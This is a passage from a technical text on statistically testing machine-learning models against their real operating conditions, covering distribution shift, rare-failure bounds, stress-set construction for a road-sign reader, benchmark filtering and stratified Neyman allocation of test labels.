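The classifier's score also gives a minimum for the total variation distance d between the two sources, the same distance that appears in the shift limit. The best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + d/2, so an accuracy of 60% means that d is at least 20%.

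A poor score is much weaker evidence, since a better classifier might have succeeded. The check is also weak at detecting small shifts. Suppose 1% of the test set and 10% of the field photographs show fog, with the share of clear weather falling by the same amount. This shift triples the road-sign reader's failure rate, yet even the best possible classifier could identify the origin of only 54.5% of the photographs. It would need about 760 photographs for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it was doing better than guessing. If fog rose only from 1% to 2%, it would need about 62,000, whereas counting the foggy photographs would reveal the change with about 1,800 from each source. Counting is therefore the better check for named conditions, and the classifier is useful for differences that nobody thought to name, such as a new camera position.

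A successful classifier may also have picked up a harmless difference, such as image format. The tester should look at the photographs it sorted most confidently and ask whether the difference could affect the model's failures. Zhao proposes judging a profile more directly, by whether it helps predict what happens in later operation.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

A well-known experiment shows how hard it can be to match an existing test set, even by following the original procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They took images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same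 time as the originals.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Chance could account for only about one point of the drop, as the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost less than older ones.

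They had tried to prevent such a difference. For each ImageNet candidate, they measured the share of human annotators who agreed that the image showed the labelled object, then chose new images whose shares matched those of the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching step had caused most of the drop.

With only about ten annotators per image, the measured share was noisy. The Flickr candidates were mostly of lower quality than the ImageNet images, so a candidate's high score was often due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. After ten tosses each, a few fair coins will also have landed heads every time, and they will seem to match the rigged coins until they are tossed again.

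Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurements with 40 annotators per image. The average share had originally been 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. In the repeat it was 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were harder to recognise, as Recht and colleagues had said. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore came from an error in matching, and it is weaker evidence about the models' ability to handle new data than it seemed in 2019.

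The same error could easily affect the carmaker. Suppose fog makes up 10% of driving on the foggy coast but only 1% of the carmaker's photo library, and an automatic detector tags photographs as foggy. The detector correctly tags 95% of foggy photographs and wrongly tags 2% of the rest, so it would tag 11.3% of the coastal photographs. If the tester filled 11.3% of the test set with tagged photographs from the library, the frequencies would appear to match, but only about 3.7% of the test set would show fog. The test would give a failure rate of about 2.8% when the true coastal rate is 5.3%. To find the error, the tester needs a second, independent reading of the weather, because the readings used for selection will always appear to match.

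### Uncertain profiles for language models

For a language model, even what counts as one use is unclear. A customer's billing dispute may take one message or ten, and each later message depends on the model's earlier answers. Zhao suggests counting the whole dispute as one input and stating a rule for when it ends.

Even a sample with the right share of every topic could mislead if its prompts are tidier than those of real users. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points.

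Testers can make the assumed mix of tasks an explicit part of the reliability calculation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HIP-LLM. The tester estimates the model's success rate for each kind of task and weights it by that kind's share of use. Reliability is then the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without failing, assuming each task starts in a fresh session.

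They tried three mixes of two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The two GPT-4o scores that Zhao reports come from this work: 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Simple averages of those scores give:

| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next ten tasks |
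|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models look similar if most of the tasks are from BoolQ, but GPT-4o would almost never complete ten in a row if most were from RACE-H. The mix matters less for Sonnet 4.5 because its two scores are closer together. A tester who is unsure of the right mix can therefore worry less about it if the model does about equally well on every type of task.

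The 55.2% is a little suspicious, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test, and elsewhere in their paper Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on it. The arithmetic still works for any model with uneven scores. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the default mix by the number of questions in each dataset, and they say this is no substitute for data on real use.

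Tunctürk and colleagues replace a single profile with a range. In the chemical study, three models read each page and a majority vote decides the answer. If 20% of requests concern chemicals with one hazard statement, they estimate that the voting system fails between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time, a range that reflects uncertainty about the models. When they allowed the 20% to be anything from 5% to 35%, the range widened to between about 2.9% and 6.7%. Most of the width still came from uncertainty about the models, so further tests would narrow it more than further data on use would. That conclusion is tentative because they tested only nine chemicals and chose both the 20% and the 5% to 35% interval for illustration.

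An acceptance test should use the worst profile in the range. The road-sign reader stays within its 3% limit only if fog makes up at most about 4.2% of driving. If the carmaker knows only that the share is between 1% and 6%, it needs better weather data to show that the model passes, however many photographs it tests.

### What a perfect sample cannot show

Suppose the tester knows the profile exactly and draws a perfectly random sample from it. If a condition has a share p of use, a sample of n inputs will miss it completely with probability

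(1 − p)^n

If a condition occurs in 0.1% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If the model's use includes fifty such conditions, which together make up 5% of inputs, the sample will miss 18 of them on average. The tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of at least one example of a given condition, and one example is very little evidence of how well the model handles it. Collecting the 19 photographs needed to show that a condition's failure rate is at most 15% would take about 19,000 random inputs. Looking for the condition deliberately and putting it in a stress set usually takes less work.

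Rare failures cause a similar problem even when every condition is present. Suppose the model passes all n tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests. Any failures raise the number:

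| Failures allowed | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Someone who starts with 30,000 tests and moves down a row after each failure gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

A test that allows no failures will also often reject models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

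The formula makes two optimistic assumptions: that the tests are independent and that the oracle detects every failure. Tunctürk and colleagues collected 267 usable answers by asking three models about each of nine chemicals ten times, and they put the effective number of independent tests between 9 and 267. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, and the number of tests needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000.

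### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

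That is the minimum. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The developer would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate than human drivers are safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

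*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the calculations yielding billions of miles use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the two figures above, because nearly 100 deaths are expected in both calculations, but the objection is right for much safer cars. For a car with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles. That is too few, because even a car with no deaths would have to drive 275 million, a figure that does not depend on the normal distribution.

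More frequent events are much easier to measure. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. The rate for human drivers was 3.90, a statistically significant difference. The human rate also had to be representative of where Waymo's cars drive, so Waymo weighted it by location, since it was 7.47 in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix.

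Those 170.7 million miles are too few to show that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in them, they would support only an upper limit of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so more miles of the same kind would still not represent the driving behind the human rate.

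## Choosing rare and unseen inputs

A random sample of 1,000 photographs for the road-sign reader would contain about ten foggy ones, and perhaps none of a temporary sign in fog at night. A tester who wants such photographs has to search for them, stage them or make them from ordinary ones. Testers can build a stress set in several ways, each of which misses failures that another would reveal.

### Where training data are thin

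Testers can look for gaps in the training data and test inputs that fall within them. The Defense Department's 2024 framework advises this because a model's responses may change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose the training photographs show signs from less than 40 metres away and from more than 80, with hardly any in between. Good results in both ranges would not prove that the model can read a sign at 60 metres. Partly for this reason, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering recommends repeated rounds of testing that continue after the system enters service.

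To find which named conditions are rare, the tester only has to count the training photographs in each. To find gaps in the training data that nobody has named, a program can compress every image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The space of these lists is called the latent space. A candidate photograph with few training photographs near it in that space is a good one to test.

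The method can only select from the candidates it has, so it can't select a snowy photograph if the collection has none. It also leads the tester to use fewer familiar inputs, such as photographs taken in clear weather, where about half of the road-sign reader's failures occur.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures occur only when several conditions combine. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that accidents involve multiple conditions, and mention a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. A white truck is easy to see against a dark hillside but hard against a bright sky, so a tester who varied only the truck or only the background could miss the problem.

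Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible pairs (or triples) of conditions that appear at least once in a test set. Suppose the carmaker varies the weather (clear, rain or fog), the light (day or night), the sign (permanent or temporary) and the lens (clean or dirty). These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 full combinations. There are six pairs of weather and light, six of weather and sign, six of weather and lens, and four for each of the three remaining choices of two factors, which makes 30 pairs. Six photographs can cover them all:

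| Photograph | Weather | Light | Sign | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Permanent | Clean |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Temporary | Dirty |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Permanent | Dirty |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Temporary | Clean |
| 5 | Fog | Day | Temporary | Clean |
| 6 | Fog | Night | Permanent | Dirty |

Any two columns contain every possible pair of their values. This takes at least six photographs, because weather and light alone make six pairs and each photograph shows only one of them. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair.

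The table covers only 24 of the 44 possible triples. One missing triple is a temporary sign in fog at night, so a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are combined would go unnoticed. Covering every triple takes 12 photographs.

Some combinations can't occur, and the tester has to leave them out. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints rule out two of 36 combinations. Deleting an impossible row from the test table could leave a possible pair of values untested, because that row may be the only one that contains the pair.

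The method assumes that combinations of only a few factors cause most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) states. Experience with conventional software supports this. For learned models, the evidence in *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning* is encouraging but weaker. On four tabular datasets with 6 to 24 features each, the three or four most important features were enough to reproduce 78% to 83% of a model's predictions. That result is less impressive if one answer dominates the data, since always giving that answer would also reproduce many predictions. The remaining predictions, about a fifth, could easily include the rare cases that a stress set is meant to test.

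Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, adapted coverage to learned models by comparing the test data with the training data:

share of new pairs = pairs in the test data that are absent from the training data ÷ all pairs in the test data

If the carmaker's test set contains all 30 pairs and its training data contains only 27 of them, 3 of the 30 pairs (10%) are new. Photographs that contain a new pair are natural candidates for a stress set.

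To test this, Cody and colleagues trained a model on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated copies. They described each image by its digit, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it had and its region of the latent space. Of the 10,000 digits rotated by 30 degrees, 375 had a new pair of these values. The model read 51% of those correctly and 76% of the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 18% and 49%.

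Images with new pairs were therefore harder, but this result depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the latent-space region, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the amount of ink or the presence of a loop. They present their results as refuting Li and colleagues' claim that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. This is only partly convincing. Li and colleagues were criticising coverage measured inside a neural network, whereas Cody and colleagues measured coverage of the inputs. A rotated digit also isn't a very natural input.

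### Why one example is not enough

Many faults in conventional programs are deterministic, so a combination of inputs that triggers one fails every time, and a single test reveals it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that this does not carry over to learned models, because training adjusts a model through repeated examples, and a combination that occurs only once in the training data may not influence the model at all. Ordinary coverage measures only whether a combination appears, so one foggy photograph of a temporary sign counts the same as a thousand.

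They therefore count how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study on one public dataset with several classical learning algorithms, they found that uneven frequencies could either raise or lower a model's performance. Measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. A tester can use the counts to decide where to look, but has to run the model to find out whether it fails there. In *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) consider comparisons of these frequencies promising for both building datasets and validating models.

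One example is also too few in a test set. If the model misreads 15% of temporary signs in fog, a single photograph has an 85% chance of missing the weakness, while 19 photographs have a 95% chance of exposing it. Using 19 different photographs for each of the table's six rows takes 114 photographs and gives every pair at least 19. The tester should also rearrange the rows between rounds, because otherwise every foggy daytime photograph will show a temporary sign through a clean lens.

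### Changing ordinary inputs

Rare photographs are hard to collect, so testers often make them by altering ordinary ones. They add fog, blur or noise in measured steps and record the model's accuracy at each step. These changes are called corruptions or perturbations. Because the altered photograph shows the same object, the original label usually still applies, and any drop in accuracy comes from the change.

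The rotated digits show why several steps are better than one. The model read 99% of upright digits correctly, 95% at 15 degrees, 75% at 30 and 44% at 45. A tester who stopped at 15 degrees would have thought the model handled rotation well. But testers can only make the changes they think of, and artificial fog may lack the glare and wet lens that come with real fog.

A metamorphic test compares two of a model's outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. The tester first states a relation that should hold, such as "making the photograph slightly darker does not change the reading", then runs the model on the original and the darker copy. If the readings differ, at least one is wrong. The tester can also expect a specific change. If the model lists all the signs in a scene, hiding one behind a grey patch should remove only that sign from the list.

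Metamorphic tests take little work because they can use unlabelled photographs, but they miss consistent mistakes, so a model that reads a 50 km/h limit as 80 in both versions passes. They can also raise false alarms if the relation doesn't hold, for instance when the darker copy is too dark for anyone to read.

### Following the model's uncertainty

Many models give a probability for each possible answer, and a tester with a large unlabelled collection can start with the photographs on which the model is least sure. A common score, DeepGini, is

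1 − sum of the squared probabilities

The DeepGini score is about 0.04 if the model gives one sign a probability of 98% and another 2%, and 0.5 if it gives each 50%. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which DeepGini found more misclassified inputs than several rival measures.

The score doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, as the model may well be about a new sign that looks like a familiar one. The score also tends to favour unusual inputs. Huang and colleagues found that the images DeepGini chose from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, came from parts of the latent space about a quarter as dense as those of randomly chosen images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they were about a seventh as dense.

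### Failures that could happen in use

A stress input can be so artificial that a model's failure on it is little evidence of a problem on the road. This is a particular risk with adversarial examples, which differ only slightly from inputs the model gets right but cause it to give wrong answers. Search programs can find these examples in large numbers, and many contain speckle patterns that no camera would record.

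In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose that testers look for "operational" adversarial examples, those relatively likely to occur in use. Citing Adams's 5,000-year faults, they argue that testers shouldn't spend a limited budget on equivalent faults in learned models. Their standard is stricter than realism, since a photograph of a sign buried in snow is realistic, but a carmaker that sold only in Malta could safely ignore it. They exclude deliberate attacks because it is hard to describe attackers' behaviour with a probability distribution.

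Their proposed method has five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile and build a dataset that matches it.
2. Choose starting inputs, called seeds, that are common in use and likely to be close to a failure.
3. Alter each seed in search of failures, while keeping the altered versions natural.
4. Retrain the model on the failures.
5. Estimate the model's reliability, and return to step 2 if it is too low.

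Naturalness matters in step 3 because nobody can estimate how probable each individual image is. The tester instead estimates how common a small group of similar images is, then uses naturalness as a substitute for probability within the group. Zhao and colleagues also want the search to use the gradient to find the small pixel changes that would increase the model's error fastest. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiments.

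### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

Huang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, built a working version of the search and tested it on five image datasets. The search is "hierarchical" because it deals separately with which images are common and which small alterations look natural.

**Finding common images.** A neural network compresses each training image into 4 to 32 numbers. A statistical estimate then shows how crowded each part of this latent space is.

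To choose seeds, the program multiplies the density around each candidate by the model's predicted fragility there, and keeps the candidates with the highest products. It has to predict fragility because measuring it would use up the test budget. One predictor is the size of the gradient, and another is how close the model's output is to its output for an image with a different label. Their correlations with measured robustness were between 0.56 and 0.79.

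**Altering the seeds.** The program makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of a seed, keeps the more promising ones, combines them and makes further random changes. At first it favours copies that push the model towards a wrong answer. Once most of the copies fool the model, it also favours those that look like the original. If too few then fool the model, it drops the second preference and returns to favouring wrong answers alone. When the preference for natural-looking copies was strong, about 60% of copies still fooled the model with this switching, compared with none without it.

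No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount (3% of the brightness range for the house-number images). Huang and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart. A copy that stays within half that distance of its seed should therefore keep the seed's label.

The program selects for crowdedness, so its seeds predictably came from more crowded regions than random seeds did, by a factor of about 3.5 to 12. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, it found nearby failures for 68% of its own seeds but only 21% of random ones. PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient, found them for more of both, 79% and 42%. But its altered digits were much less natural. By a common measure of the difference between two sets of images, they were about 17 times as far from the originals as the program's were. On the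 house numbers, this difference was only about 13% larger for PGD, so the program's gain in naturalness there was modest.

Huang and colleagues then retrained the models on the failures each method had found and tested them on other altered images, all of which the original models had misread. The table gives the results after retraining with 5,000 altered images. Coverage-guided testing here means searching for inputs that activate as much of the network as possible.

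| Source of the retraining images | Digits: altered images read correctly | Digits: ordinary images read correctly | House numbers: altered images read correctly | House numbers: ordinary images read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 48.9% | 98.8% | 38.6% | 85.7% |
| PGD attack | 84.1% | 97.1% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| Distribution-aware testing | 96.7% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

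Distribution-aware testing clearly did best on the altered images. But the comparison somewhat favoured it, because the final test used natural-looking alterations of common images, the kind of input this method searches for.

More worryingly, the retrained model's failure rate on ordinary house numbers more than doubled, from 5.1% to 11.3%. By simple arithmetic, inputs like the altered ones would have to make up almost 7% of real use before the retrained model failed less often overall than the original. A developer could therefore fix thousands of plausible failures and still deliver a less reliable model.

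### Test items chosen because one model fails on them

Researchers who compare language models also select inputs on which a model fails, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test set. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this rewards models for being "different without being better". Suppose models A and B each fail on 10 of 100 questions, with no failures in common. A test set made up of A's failures would leave out B's, so A would score 0% and B 100%, although they are equally good. Selection also removes questions that test skills A has mastered, even if the task requires those skills and another model might lack them.

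*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 18 models and four sets of language questions. For each model, a filtering program trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that enough of the classifiers got right. One of the sets asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

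The rankings changed with the choice of filter model, and a model usually fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model. Phang and colleagues say some instability is to be expected, since scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few answers could change the order. They still consider such sets usable, because stronger filters made the questions harder for models in general, not just for the filter model.

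The objection is sound for comparisons but matters much less for tests meant to find failures. A carmaker that wants to repair model A needs photographs on which A fails, whether or not they would be a fair test of B. The problem arises only if the carmaker then uses the same photographs to choose between A and B. Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest a fairer way to use such searches: holding competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several models.

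Testers can also select items with a panel of models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 14 filters, including one that keeps items with an average pass rate between 5% and 95% across the panel. A single model can still decide whether an item stays. This filter drops an item that every model always passes, but keeps it if one model always fails, because the average then falls to about 89%. Filtering can also raise or lower the scores of the models used for it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical-safety questions, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Its developers therefore checked whether those families scored better than three models not used for filtering.

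### When new events look implausible

Distribution-aware testing selects inputs from regions with many training examples, while methods that search for thin training data select them from regions with few or none. Huang and colleagues assume that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the training data, which they say they want to relax in later versions. If this assumption is wrong, their method directs the search away from conditions that have become common.

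In ordinary driving, fog contributes least to the road-sign reader's operational failure rate, so a rule that ranks conditions by their frequency times the model's failure rate in them puts fog last. On the foggy coast, the same rule puts fog first, because fog contributes 4.0 percentage points there and clear weather only 0.81. The ranking therefore depends on whether the tester already knows about the change in driving conditions. Zhao and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they want testers to estimate the operational profile separately and note that it can change after deployment.

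Estimating the profile separately helps only with foreseeable changes. A face-recognition test in which most people wore medical masks would have seemed absurd in 2019, but a year later it would have been representative of many streets. Any filter that measures plausibility by resemblance to past data will reject such events, even though handling them is a large part of resilience.

It seems better to ask whether the input could occur in the real world. This test would include masks, flooded roads and signs from a newly opened border crossing, even if the records contain none of them, but exclude speckle that no lens or sensor could create. The tester can write down how each stress input might arise and let someone who knows the setting challenge the explanation. This keeps unprecedented events in the stress set, though it doesn't show how probable they are. Language models need other checks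 of realism, since people can type almost anything.

### Who labels an input nobody has seen before

A test failure is valid only if the oracle is right, and the oracle is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ghamizi and colleagues report that researchers generally assume an altered input keeps its original label. If a program blends two images, the new label is a weighted mixture of the original two. None of the 30 papers they reviewed addressed how to produce better labels.

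The assumption that an altered image keeps its original label can fail. Huang and colleagues show a digit that began as a 7 but looks like a 1 after a rival method altered it. A model that answered "1" would be right, but the test would record a failure. Two rival methods changed images by 7 to 28 times the distance within which the label should still hold. Keeping alterations small avoids this problem, but it also excludes heavy fog, snow and most other changes that a driver would notice.

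For larger changes, the tester can establish the correct answer in advance. The carmaker could put up a known sign on a test track and wait for fog, or photograph a sign on a clear day and again in a snowstorm. The tester then knows what the sign says, even if nobody could read it in the fog or snow image. The tester must still decide whether the model should read such a sign or hand over to the driver.

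When nobody knows the answer in advance, a panel of people has to judge, and they may disagree. In the filtered sets that Phang and colleagues studied, annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several datasets of this type.

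Choosing inputs because the model fails on them raises the proportion with wrong labels. Suppose the carmaker has 10,000 photographs with 1% of the labels wrong, and the model misreads 1% of the signs. Among the 9,900 correctly labelled photographs, it misreads about 99. Among the 100 mislabelled ones, it reads about 99 correctly, but these also count as failures because the readings don't match the labels. About half of the stress set would then be mislabelled, and retraining on it would teach the model to repeat the labellers' mistakes. Someone therefore has to check the label of every apparent failure before it enters the stress set, with the option of marking the sign as unreadable.

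## Dividing the test budget and weighting the results

A tester who adds extra fog, snow and temporary signs to a test set has to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in use. Survey statisticians worked out the method in the 1930s and 1940s. It lets testers use one set of labelled tests both to find failures and to decide whether to accept the model.

### The stratified estimate

The tester first calculates a failure rate for each condition, then combines the rates using each condition's share of real use:

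estimated operational failure rate = sum over all c of P(c) × f(c) ÷ n(c)

Here n(c) is the number of labelled photographs from condition c, and f(c) is the number the model got wrong. If the tester picked the photographs within each condition at random, f(c) ÷ n(c) is correct on average, and so is the whole sum. This is true no matter how the tester divided the labels among the conditions, as long as each got some.

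Suppose the carmaker divides 1,000 labels equally between clear weather, night rain and fog. It should expect about 3 failures in clear weather, 17 in night rain and 133 in fog. The raw failure rate would be 15.3%, almost nine times the true rate of 1.75%. The stratified estimate would be 1.75% on average, because each clear photograph has a weight of 2.7 and each foggy one a weight of 0.03.

Any single estimate will miss the truth by some amount. The standard error measures the typical size of that miss over repeated samples:

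(standard error)² = sum over all c of P(c)² × S(c)² ÷ n(c), where S(c)² = r(c) × (1 − r(c))

S(c) is the spread of individual results in condition c. It is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and has a maximum of 0.5 when the model fails half the time.

### Neyman allocation

One more label in condition c lowers the squared standard error by about P(c)² × S(c)² ÷ n(c)². If that reduction is larger in fog than in clear weather, the tester gains by moving a label from clear weather to fog. The gains run out when the reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when

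n(c) is proportional to P(c) × S(c)

Statisticians call this division Neyman allocation, after the same Jerzy Neyman who applied the word "representative" to methods instead of samples. It gives more labels to conditions that are common and to those where the model's results are hard to predict. Under proportional allocation, which gives fog 10 of the 1,000 labels, adding a foggy photograph would lower the squared standard error more than twenty times as much as adding a clear one.

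The table compares four ways to divide the 1,000 labels. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Clear / night rain / fog | Standard error, overall failure rate | Standard error, fog | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.39 | 15.5 | 18 |
| Equal thirds | 0.50 | 2.7 | 153 |
| Neyman: 785 / 172 / 43 | 0.36 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 200 reserved for fog: 656 / 144 / 200 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 94 |

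Neyman allocation necessarily gives the best overall estimate, but only by a small margin. Its estimate of the fog rate is still rather imprecise, because the formula minimises the overall error and doesn't account for anything else the carmaker wants to know.

The allocation in the last row seems best here. The tester first reserves 200 labels for fog and then applies Neyman's rule to the other 800. The overall estimate is as precise as under proportional allocation, the standard error in fog is less than a quarter as large, and the tester finds about five times as many failures. The only drawback is a slightly less precise estimate for clear weather. The same results are more useful if driving conditions change. On the foggy coast, for example, the estimate of 5.3% would have a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 under proportional allocation.

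This trade-off gets worse for a model that rarely fails. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3% for a representative sample. For a sample that isn't representative, the tester has to multiply that limit by the largest weight, which raises it to about 0.4% with 200 labels reserved for fog and 0.8% with equal thirds. The limit rises because these samples contain fewer of the clear scenes in which most driving takes place. To support a claim of a very low failure rate, a tester therefore needs most of the labels in the common conditions.

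### Allocating labels before the failure rates are known

To use Neyman's rule, the tester needs to know the spread of results in each condition. That spread depends on the failure rates the test is supposed to measure, so the tester has to start from a guess.

Moderately wrong guesses do little harm. If the tester guessed a failure rate of 0.1% on clear photographs when the true rate is 1%, the rule would divide the labels 537 / 370 / 93 and give a standard error of 0.40 points, about the same as proportional allocation. A guess of 0.01% would move so many labels away from clear weather that the standard error would rise to 0.55 points, worse than equal thirds.

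*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when the spreads came from a model's own predictions. Once the predictions were calibrated, so that answers with a stated confidence of 80% were right about 80% of the time, Neyman allocation did at least as well as random sampling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also finds that Neyman allocation can help or harm, depending on the items and on the model whose scores guide it.

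A small pilot test is a natural source of guesses, but it can miss rare failures. If the tester labels 50 clear photographs first, there is a 61% chance that none is a failure. The estimated spread would then be zero, and under Neyman's rule the tester would label no more clear-weather photographs.

One remedy is to keep revising the guesses about each group's spread as results come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that does this with Thompson sampling: it draws a plausible value for the spread at random from the current probability distribution, then allocates tests as if that value were correct. A group with few results so far has a wide range of plausible values, so it still gets some tests.

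Another remedy is to add a constant to every estimated spread. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small language model answer each test question ten times, and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagreed in meaning. They then allocated labels for testing a larger model in proportion to

number of questions in the group × (estimated spread + 0.75)

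Since the spread can't exceed 0.5, the constant matters more than the estimate, and the most uncertain group gets at most 1.7 times as many labels per question as the most certain one.

On a set of 3,000 exam questions, they compared each method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) with that of simple random sampling. Proportional allocation reduced the error to 91% of the random-sampling level, and their rule reduced it to 84%. An ideal Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the answers in advance, reduced it to 83%. Across four test sets, their rule needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. That saving is worthwhile when each label takes an expert's time, but it is much smaller than one might expect from knowing which questions are hard.

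### Choosing individual inputs

A condition is a coarse guide to failure. In clear weather the model may be sure of most signs and unsure of a few, and a tester looking for failures would like to pick the unsure ones. In unequal-probability sampling, every photograph i in a pool of N has its own chance π(i) of selection at each draw. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator corrects for these chances:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over the n draws of z(i) ÷ (N × π(i))

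Here z(i) is 1 if the model fails on photograph i and 0 if it passes. A purely random draw would select each photograph with probability 1 ÷ N, so N × π(i) is how many times more likely photograph i was to be selected than in a purely random draw. A failure on a photograph that was ten times more likely to be selected counts as a tenth of a failure.

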